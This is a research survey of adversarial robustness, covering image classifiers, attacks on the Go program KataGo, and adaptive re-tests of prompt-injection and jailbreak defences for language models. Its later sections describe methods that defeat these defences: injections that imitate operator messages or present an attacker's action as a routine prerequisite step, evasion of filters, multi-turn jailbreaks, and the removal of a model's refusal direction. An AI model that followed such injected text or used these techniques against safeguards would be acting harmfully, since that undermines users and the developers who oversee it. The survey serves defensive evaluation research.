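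In 2023 the record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 was 71.07%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 73.71%, and Amini and colleagues then modified that network to reach 75.28%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026 and found that the modified network was still the most robust entry. The best defence therefore fails on about a quarter of test images, on a ten-class problem where the best ordinary networks reach 99.5% accuracy on clean images.

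Much of the progress came from training data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. They used different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 photographs and 50 million pictures from an image generator. With real photographs alone, the network's accuracy was 56.85% under a 40-step attack and 77.16% on clean images. With nine generated pictures for every real one, these figures rose to 73.77% and 94.40%. The gains fit the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning needs more examples.

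Wu and colleagues also separated the effect of architecture from those of size and training time. Nearly all of the improvement over the old record came from a bigger network and more training. Earlier record holders were convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image. A vision transformer with a third as many parameters scored 71.31% under AutoAttack, only 0.24 points above the old record. Enlarging it raised the score to 72.17%, and training the small version three times as long raised it to 72.52%. The large version with five times the original training reached 74.97%, along with 95.76% on clean images.

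Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far such scaling can go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on generated pictures of varying quality, and fitted the loss under attack to a formula:

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but *E* remains. *E* is higher when the images are of poorer quality. The formula showed that an earlier record holder had used too large a network for the amount of computation used in training. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of the size scored 71.59%, against 70.69% for the earlier one.

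The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however much computation a developer uses. To find out why, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best network got wrong. By the team's criterion, 727 of these were no longer valid test images, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced a clear picture of something else. Assuming people would correctly label every image the network got right, their average accuracy is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Three researchers from the same team are a very small sample, but the invalid images are a flaw in the benchmark. Excluding them raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

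Even on this more generous count, scaling alone is a poor way to reach human performance. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. They based this estimate on the training methods of the time, and better methods could reduce it a great deal. Their own best network took more than 10²¹ operations to train. Each training step requires about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, because the attacker takes ten steps for every batch of images.

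Robust models are less accurate on clean images, but the loss is easy to miss because papers rarely report how well an undefended network would have done. Bunzel compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and by 8.52 points on ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-size photographs, with the attacker limited to 4/255. The current record holder gets 6.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images wrong, nearly thirteen times the error rate of the best ordinary network. Part of that difference comes from architecture and training data, but a company that chose the robust model would still have to accept all of it.

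### Attacks outside the training limit

All of these records assume that the attacker stays within the limit used in training. Amini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at 8/255 and then attacked it with larger perturbations. Accuracy under attack fell from 49.12% at the training limit to 28.12% at 12/255 and 11.97% at 16/255. Hou and colleagues also measured a drop for PORT, a stronger training method, from 55.14% at 8/255 to 17.80% at 16/255 and 0.30% at 32/255.

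The result was milder when Amini and colleagues measured the change differently, attacking their ResNet-18 with changes whose total Euclidean length was at most 128/255. Such an attacker can concentrate the whole change on a few values, which was not possible in the training attacks. The network still labelled 59.98% of images correctly, so some protection carried over to a kind of attack not used in training. However, *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the leaderboard against attacks under three measures of distance, and reports worst-case failures that a test with a single measure misses.

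These are easy versions of the unforeseen attack, since they all still add numbers to pixel values. A rotation or a change of lighting differs more from the attacks used in training. Tramèr and Boneh also proved that protection against one kind of change can conflict with protection against another. Developers can add more kinds of change to the training, but only ones they have thought of.

### Gains from architecture and gains from training

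Some researchers have tried to build resistance into the network itself. The most rigorous designs limit how fast the output can change as the input changes. In a *Lipschitz-limited* network, the list of class scores moves by at most *L* times the Euclidean length of the change to the input. If *L* is 1 and the winning class leads by 0.2, there is a certified guarantee that no input change shorter than 0.2/√2, or about 0.14, can alter the result.

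*LipShiFT* (2025) applies the idea to a vision transformer. Under AutoAttack on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, it beat two earlier Lipschitz-limited networks by 7.48 and 2.18 points. The guarantee is worth having, but it covers a much weaker attacker than the Euclidean track of RobustBench does, because the test limited changes to each image to 36/255, also about 0.14, while RobustBench allows 0.5.

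*Purification* cleans the picture before the network classifies it. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines systems that compress and rebuild each image, which should remove an attacker's small changes. One compressor did well against attackers who calculated gradients through it, but its accuracy collapsed when they approximated the gradients or did without them. It had hidden the information that attackers use without removing the weakness, a fault known as *gradient masking*. Compressors that rebuild more realistic pictures lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks, so their robustness is more likely to be real. Gradient masking has also misled other designers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, cut one defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

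Dictionary-structured layers show most clearly why researchers should separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Such a layer represents its input as a combination of a few learned patterns and discards whatever the patterns cannot express. Earlier work had found that this helps against random noise, and Hou and colleagues confirmed it. But when they attacked the same network with projected gradient descent, its accuracy fell to 0.01%, or 0.13% with the best settings they tried.

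Hou and colleagues traced the weakness to the layer's use of squared errors, which can let a few very large errors dominate the result. Attackers can create such errors. The researchers' *elastic* version replaces part of the squared error with the absolute error, which grows more slowly. When they combined it with adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 42.14% to 52.90%.

That is a large gain, but the starting point was low. The comparable network of Amini and colleagues scored 47.77% without any special layers, although they used test images to choose their best training checkpoint, which inflates the figure. Elastic layers added only 1.16 points to the stronger PORT method and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.83 points.

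The current record also depends on a change to the network, called MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues apply after training. They calculate the mean and standard deviation of each channel, a group of related values inside the network, over the training images. They then replace any value close to its channel's mean with the mean itself. Small variations around the mean carry little information about clean images, but an attacker can exploit them. On Bartoldson and colleagues' network, MeanSparse raised accuracy under attack by 1.57 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.05 points.

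The method has almost no effect by itself. The table shows accuracy under attack at 8/255 for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The attacks differ between rows, so the useful comparison is between the before and after figures within each cell.

| Change to the network | With ordinary training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse (Amini and colleagues) | 0.00% → 0.01% | 49.12% → 51.36% |
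| Plain dictionary layers (Hou and colleagues) | at most 0.13% after the change | 42.14% → 43.70% |
| Elastic dictionary layers (Hou and colleagues) | no figure | 42.14% → 52.90% |
| Elastic dictionary layers, PORT training (Hou and colleagues) | no figure | 55.14% → 56.30% |

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes another add-on, which raises an adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy under attack by 4.99 points but modestly lowers its clean accuracy. In these experiments, changing the architecture helps when combined with adversarial training but works very poorly in place of it.

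The MeanSparse record may be an overestimate, because replacing a range of values with a constant makes the gradient zero over that range, and AutoAttack depends heavily on gradients. Amini and colleagues checked for this gradient masking with an attack that uses no gradients, and the improvement remained. They also designed an attack around their own method, which reduced accuracy only from 55.50% to 55.26%, well above the 51.56% of the unmodified network. These checks are sensible, but they ran them on ResNet-18, not on the record-holding network. The record is only 0.31 points above the vision transformer of Wu and colleagues, so correcting even a small overestimate could reverse the order of the two networks.

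### Three defences for a Go program

In Go, an attacker may play any legal move, so there is no limit on the size of an attack. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that beats KataGo with a *cyclic attack*. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then captures the ring. One of the researchers learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

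In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to fix this weakness. They chose Go partly because it should favour the defender. Go programs play far better than any human on average, the attacker has only a limited set of moves, and playing well does not fundamentally conflict with playing robustly. Amateurs can also easily learn to defend against the cyclic attack.

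For each defence, Tseng and colleagues trained attackers against a frozen copy of the defended program. The attackers could run its neural network on any position but had no access to its weights. The table gives their win rates. The last column compares the computation used to train each attacker, including earlier versions it started from, with the computation used to train the defended program.

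| Defended program | Attacker | Visits by defender | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (2022) | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Known positions (May 2023) | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Known positions (December 2023) | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Known positions (December 2023) | New "gift" attacker | 512 | 91% | 6% |
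| Known positions (May 2024) | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Known positions (May 2024) | Same attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Same attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Fresh cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic attacker | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
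| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence, training on known attack positions. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack, and this share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples. This method is closer to patching than to strict adversarial training, because the positions came from known attacks. The original attacker no longer won any games, but after researchers retrained it, it was winning 47% of games by May 2023.

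The December 2023 version of KataGo had been trained this way for a year, and Tseng and colleagues beat it with a variant of the cyclic attack and a new "gift" attack. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, then cannot take a stone back because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions. In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks to the training. Tseng and colleagues retrained a cyclic attacker again, and it won 75% of its games against the May 2024 version.

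The retraining took little computation. By their figures, the last attacker needed about 293 days on a single graphics processor, on top of the 3,378 that had gone into its predecessor. KataGo's own training between December 2023 and May 2024 took about 8,029. Most of that went into ordinary play, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but an attacker who already has one working attack clearly doesn't need to start again when the developer defends against it.

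For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker against the current program and training the program to beat that attacker. In each of nine rounds, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. With enough search, it quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time and remained strong against earlier ones.

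Attackers trained against the final program still won. One, which had not trained against any of the intermediate versions, used only 5% of the program's training compute and won 81% of games when the program searched 512 visits. Its win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits, so the training rounds had provided some protection. Extra search was less effective against the last attacker in the series, which had trained for longer. All of these attackers used variants of the cyclic attack, changing the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. A human player would barely notice these changes and could handle them equally well.

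Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them, which limited the number of rounds. The defence also weakened the program in ordinary play. With the same amount of search, the undefended KataGo of 2022 beat the final program in 66% of games.

KataGo's network is convolutional, and its developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge small groups of stones by a rule that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer from scratch on games against itself. With enough search, it played at the level of top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it without retraining and 78% after retraining. Each attacker was trained with more computation than the transformer, but only because the transformer's training was short.

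The new program had the same weakness as KataGo, though it shared neither KataGo's weights nor its architecture, so replacing a model may not remove an old weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program faces only opponents that choose moves the way it does. They also cite later work on a hybrid of convolutional and transformer networks, which did better on a set of cyclic positions than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

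### Relevance to language models

The most encouraging result on images is that classifiers given multi-step adversarial training resist attacks invented later, as long as those attacks stay within the limit used in training. Text has no equally natural limit, so the developer must choose which attacks to generate during training, and resisting those may be little evidence that the model will resist a technique the generator never produces.

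The amount of computation is another difference. The record-setting classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues, which only sorts tiny pictures into ten classes, needed about a fortieth of the computation that their formula gives for Llama 7B, a small language model from 2023. Multiplying the computation for every training step by nine is tolerable in a laboratory experiment but much less so in the full training of a large language model.

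Go is the better comparison in one respect, because the attacker can make any legal move and has to discover a strategy. Tseng and colleagues argue that if superhuman programs cannot become robust in a narrow, well-defined game, more open-ended systems will probably be harder to protect. I think the argument is right about the danger of testing only on old attacks, because the defended programs looked almost unbeatable until somebody trained a new opponent.

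The argument from Go to language models has gaps, though. If self-play caused the weakness, it may be partly specific to programs that learn by playing against themselves, whereas language models learn from text by many people. A language model can also decline a request or ask the user what they meant, while a Go program has to answer every move. And a company can reduce the harm from its email assistant's mistakes by limiting what the assistant can do, but nothing outside KataGo's network and search can reduce the damage from a bad move once it is played.

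## Published defences tested again by attackers who adapt

Researchers have tested dozens of published defences much as Tseng and colleagues tested the Go programs. They take a defence whose inventors reported good results, design an attack specifically for it, and compare the new result with the original. They keep the inventors' threat model, because an attacker with extra powers could succeed without disproving the original claim.

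### Three re-tests of image defences

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting altered images so that a system can reject them. They first simulated an attacker who did not know that a detector existed. Even then, six of the ten did much worse than their inventors had reported, mainly because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. They then tailored an attack to each detector, with full knowledge of its parameters, and evaded all ten.

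One defence adds an extra label for altered images and trains the network to use it. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by people who didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner ran their attack directly on the defended network, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the undefended network.

Another detector switches off random parts of the network and checks whether its answers stay the same. It caught 60% of the altered images in the first attack tailored to it. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's weakness to the loss function that guided their search, and with a better one they fooled the detector 98% of the time. It was still the best of the ten. On photographs, the changes had to be about five times larger than without the detector, though people still could not see them.

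Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The inventors of all nine claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model, but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on *obfuscated gradients*, a form of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. Athalye and colleagues found three causes and a way around each:

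- Some defences process the picture in a way that has no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression. The attacker runs this step normally, but ignores it when calculating the gradient.
- Some defences are random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some defences repeat a calculation so many times that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, which avoids the repeated calculation.

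Athalye and colleagues used these techniques to break six of the seven defences completely and one partly. One of the defences randomly resizes and pads each picture before classification. They reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero with an attack over a larger set of random choices, which its inventors had dismissed as computationally impossible.

The two defences that performed about as well as claimed both used adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues still had 47% accuracy at a limit of about 8/255. The other network had 15% accuracy at half that limit, close to the 16% its inventors had claimed. Athalye and colleagues believe that the method of Mądry and colleagues leaves the gradient informative. Athalye and colleagues' attacks on it succeeded on some images, and Mądry and colleagues had already checked for signs of gradient masking. Such signs include a single-step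 attack that works better than a multi-step one, and an attacker who still fails when allowed to change the picture without limit.

Adversarial training is not enough if the attack used in training is weak. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, well below what Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

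These results changed how developers of defences tested their work. Almost none used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for the whole field. But they reported the results for every defence they selected, and all the developers who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

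A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. For example, one defence keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network. It is designed to ruin the gradient by making the output jump after tiny changes to the input. Combined with adversarial training, it had a claimed accuracy of 50.0% under attack. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly shifted copies of the picture and reduced accuracy to 0.16%. As with thermometer encoding, adding the defence had made adversarial training worse.

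Tramèr and colleagues also broke a detector with a claimed detection rate of 71.4%. Their attack altered each picture so that its class scores resembled those of an ordinary picture from another class, and the detector caught none of the altered pictures. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adaptive attacks have to be tailored to each defence.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the few image defences that withstand adaptive attacks, although it is expensive and has a narrow threat model.

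### How three trained defences for language models work

*StruQ* (2024) describes a defence against prompt injection in which ordinary code puts the developer's prompt and the untrusted text into separate, marked fields. Fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions only in the prompt field. In the inventors' tests, the models resisted many kinds of injection written by people, including some adaptive ones.

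*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the separate fields but changes the training. To make an example, the developer takes an ordinary task, such as giving a recipe for a named dish, and pastes an unrelated question into the data. The model then learns from a pair of answers. The preferred answer, *y*₊, gives the recipe, and the rejected answer, *y*₋, responds to the pasted question. For an input *x*, training minimises:

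−log σ( β [ log π(*y*₊|*x*)/π₀(*y*₊|*x*) − log π(*y*₋|*x*)/π₀(*y*₋|*x*) ] )

π is the probability the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability the original model gives it. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the original model did.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that SecAlign could teach a model to ignore whatever instruction came last, sometimes including the user's, because its training always put the injection at the end of the data. Moving about half of the injections to the beginning raised the share of AgentDojo tasks that the model completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. Fixed injections succeeded 1.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 14.7% against the undefended model.

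The injections in training were simple. Of these, 90% were plain instructions, and the rest followed a fake reply that made the original task look finished. *SecAlign* mentions optimising the injections against the model at every training step, but only as a possible extension.

The third defence targets jailbreaks. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained a model on harmful answers and ordinary conversations. At each step they compared its *internal representations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, with those of a frozen copy of the original model. Training pushes the two models' representations apart on harmful answers until they are unrelated, and keeps them close on ordinary conversations. The idea is that every jailbreak, whatever the prompt, has to make the model start producing something harmful, and the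 altered representations then disrupt the answer. With Llama-3-8B, a small open model, average attack success in their tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%.

Nasr and colleagues group StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers as defences that train against existing attacks. The label fits the first two but is questionable for Circuit Breakers, because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers, not attack prompts, and presented their method as an alternative to adversarial training. However, unlike the method of Mądry and colleagues, none of the three used an attacker that searched for the model's current weak points during training.

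### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025, later at the USENIX Security conference), Nasr and colleagues re-tested these three defences and nine others. Their attackers all repeated the same cycle of proposing an attack, scoring the result and using the promising attempts to write the next one.

The gradient attacker calculated which changes to the words would help most. The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that made five attempts in a row at each target, and the researchers updated its weights to favour what had worked. In the search attack, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrote the best earlier attempts. This attack could query the defended system up to 800 times. The human attackers were the entrants in the contest mentioned earlier, which offered $20,000 in prizes.

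The table shows the automated results. The filter results are for systems built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because they used different tests for different defences.

| Family | Defence | How it works | Attacker | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | Search | over 95% |
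| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds text optimised to make the model refuse harmful requests | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Disrupts internal representations of harmful answers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to obey only the prompt field | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
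| Training | Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's task | Search | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | Search | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | Same | Search | 94% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Same | Search | 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Same | Search | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Flags text that stops a model from repeating a secret word | Reinforcement learning | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
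| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and flags repeated actions | Search | 95% |

Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. Many successful attacks on the trained models imitated messages from the system's operator. Others presented the attacker's action as a routine step that the assistant had to finish before it could do the user's task. Such text contains no obvious order to disregard the user, so it is also hard for a filter to catch without blocking a lot of harmless text.

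Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to produce Meta-SecAlign made attacks somewhat slower. The search attack broke the original model in every scenario, with a median of 14 queries. It still succeeded against Meta-SecAlign almost every time, but the median rose to 37.

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) had already reached 100% success against Circuit Breakers by directly altering the numbers that represent the input words. An ordinary user cannot do this, but the result contradicted Zou and colleagues' claim that the defence strongly resisted such attacks. The reinforcement-learning attack later reached the same rate using only text.

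Data Sentinel's inventors trained its detector with a min-max objective, against attacks meant to evade it. The new attacker still got past it by redefining the terms of the task instead of openly replacing the task. This suggests that fixed training attacks don't explain all of these defences' failures. It fits the narrower point that training against adaptive attacks protects only against the kind of attack used in training.

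The defences did better on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without an added defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, which fits the other models they tested better than this one. They expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this. They report that results vary a lot between search runs, so part of the difference may be chance.

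Across 29 scenarios, people succeeded in 100% and automated search in 69%, but the human figure counts a scenario as broken if any entrant broke it. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Much of the human advantage therefore came from having many people with different ideas.

Nasr and colleagues left out structural defences in which the agent settles its plan before reading any untrusted text, because in most of their scenarios the attack would have been certain to fail. Their results are therefore not evidence against those defences. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that systems that control an agent's actions from outside the model had mostly been tested only against fixed attacks, and tests one of them, Progent, against adaptive attacks.

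### Other re-tests of language models

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reported this pattern in language models before Nasr and colleagues did. It found that developers had mostly tested their defences against single-message jailbreaks, although people use chatbots in long conversations. Expert human attackers who could converse with the model succeeded markedly more often against four defences than six automated attacks did. Some of their 537 successful jailbreak conversations recovered hazardous biological knowledge from a model that had undergone *unlearning*, training meant to remove such knowledge.

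Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defences for agents that use tools and bypassed all of them, with success rates consistently above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, 2025). They did this about six months before Nasr and colleagues published their results.

Newer models resist first attempts well. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented in 2026 by Jain, Hartmann and Li, language models attacked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model in 21 scenarios. The first message succeeded 0 to 1% of the time, but when the attacker could see each response and try again for up to 15 rounds, success rose to between 8.3% and 19.0%.

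Some of this increase may come from repetition alone, since fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. The comparison shows that a single-message test greatly underestimates how often a persistent attacker succeeds, but it doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of learning. The choice of attacker also matters, since the three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

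*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well nine defence configurations kept secrets from an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only one configuration, in which ordinary program code checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for defences outside the model, but secrets are unusually easy for code to check for, and it is harder for code to tell whether the user would approve of an email that an assistant is about to send.

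### Objections to the re-tests

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computation because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. Critics can object that these resources were unrealistic. Athalye and colleagues defend the same policy for images, arguing that a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. That is reasonable when attackers have a copy of the model on their own computer, but less so when they are attacking a commercial service that can limit queries or close accounts.

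The search attack rarely needed all the queries it was allowed. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the median number of queries ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. A query limit low enough to stop such an attacker could also get in the way of ordinary users.

The objection about feedback is more serious. The search attack on filters used the filter's confidence score after each attempt, and the contest entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. Someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger normally sees none of this. The success rates therefore overstate how often that person's first email would work.

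However, attackers can often practise on a purchased copy of the same product or on a similar system they build themselves. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of the system protected by the detector that switches off random parts of the network. On handwritten digits, 90% of the attacks they developed on that copy also worked on a separately trained one. Against MELON, the search attack reached a 76% success rate even without information about how the defence worked. The contest entrants also did not know which defences they might be facing.

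The opposite error, trusting a defence because an adaptive attack failed, is at least as likely. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested Google's models against each other, using groups of AI agents that shared notes as they wrote injections. Gemini 4 Argon resisted three weaker Gemini attackers in every scenario for 150 queries. When Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker, the attacks succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% within the full budget of 320.

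The injected instructions in this test were for harmless actions, so the rates may not carry over to requests that a model would recognise as dangerous. But the same defended model appeared more or less robust depending on the strength of the attacker. *PIArena* (2026), a shared platform for testing published defences, includes an attack that changes its strategy, but a very small model, Qwen3-4B, writes it, so a defence that passes could still fail against a stronger attacker.

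Even a filter that attackers can evade may be worth having, because many attackers only copy old tricks. Nasr and colleagues accept this, and their results for fixed attacks give some idea of the benefit. Without a filter, a standard injection succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 30% of scenarios. Model Armor reduced this to 28%, PromptGuard to 26%, Protect AI to 15% and PIGuard to zero. But PIGuard and Protect AI also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%, a loss of almost half. PromptGuard lowered task completion by only about two percentage points, but it blocked few attacks. A single standard injection is a narrow test, and a filter might do better against other copied attacks.

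## Training experiments on language models

The failures of StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers don't show how well the strict form of adversarial training that has held up on images works on text, because none of them used it. Text has no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes used for images, so a developer needs to know which training attacks protect a model against attacks it never trained on.

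### The attack step in text

Projected gradient descent relies on small changes to the input, which are possible with pixels but not with words. A language model reads *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The gradient gives a direction in which to move an embedding, but the resulting point almost never matches a real token. An attacker who needs real text can therefore use the gradient only to pick candidate token swaps, and must then try many of them on the model, keep the best and repeat. The best-known attack of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which builds a string of tokens to attach to a harmful request.

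R2D2, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues released in 2024 with the HarmBench test suite, put GCG inside the training loop. It protected the model well against GCG but less well against attacks that worked differently. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) criticises this approach for treating one search method as the whole threat. Training this way is also slow, because each attack requires its own search through token swaps.

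### Attacks inside the model

A cheaper method skips real tokens and attacks the embeddings directly. For a request *x*, a harmful answer *y* and a refusal *r*, the attacker looks for a change δ to the embeddings that raises

log *p*(*y* | *x* + δ) − log *p*(*r* | *x* + δ)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to an answer. The developer then adjusts the model to lower the same quantity, and adds a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary requests. Schwinn used the same kind of attack against Circuit Breakers. An ordinary user cannot, but the hope is that a model that resists it will also resist text.

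*Latent adversarial training* makes similar changes to the activations in the model's deeper layers. *Refusal-feature adversarial training*, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, computes the change with a subtraction instead of searching for it. Earlier research had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in activation space. For an activation *h* and a unit vector *u* in that direction, the attack replaces *h* with *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*, which removes the part of *h* that signals a refusal. The model then has to learn to refuse without that part.

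Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, compared several of these methods and added their own, *distributional adversarial training*. They argue that attacks on embeddings cover only inputs close to each training prompt, while people can phrase a harmful request in ways that are far from all of them. To cover more phrasings, they used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They gave it the opening of a harmful answer and had it write prompts that could have led to it. For each type of harmful request, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 most effective, 1,600 in all. They then ran the embedding attack around each one during training.

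The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request, and Best-of-N tries many random changes to the request's spelling and capitalisation. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one attack worked. The last column shows how often the model answers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as measured by XSTest.

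| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Embedding attacks | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent attacks | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Text and embedding attacks (MixAT) | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts alone | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
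| Diffusion prompts with embedding attacks | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Training on embedding attacks, which contain no text, also made the model more resistant to some text attacks outside the training set. It reduced the success rate of Best-of-N from 99% to zero and that of GCG from 39% to 4%. It did little against the fluent prompts from the diffusion model, which still succeeded 88% of the time. Training on the diffusion prompts alone had the opposite effect and left the model vulnerable to Best-of-N.

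Combining the two brought the "any attack" figure down to 36%, compared with 77% for the next best method. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 18% and 75%. But nearly all of this advantage comes from the attack that also supplied the training prompts. Against GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, the new method did about as well as training on plain embedding attacks. The test requests came from a different collection, so the model had not simply memorised prompts, but the experiment provides only weak evidence about fluent attacks from other sources.

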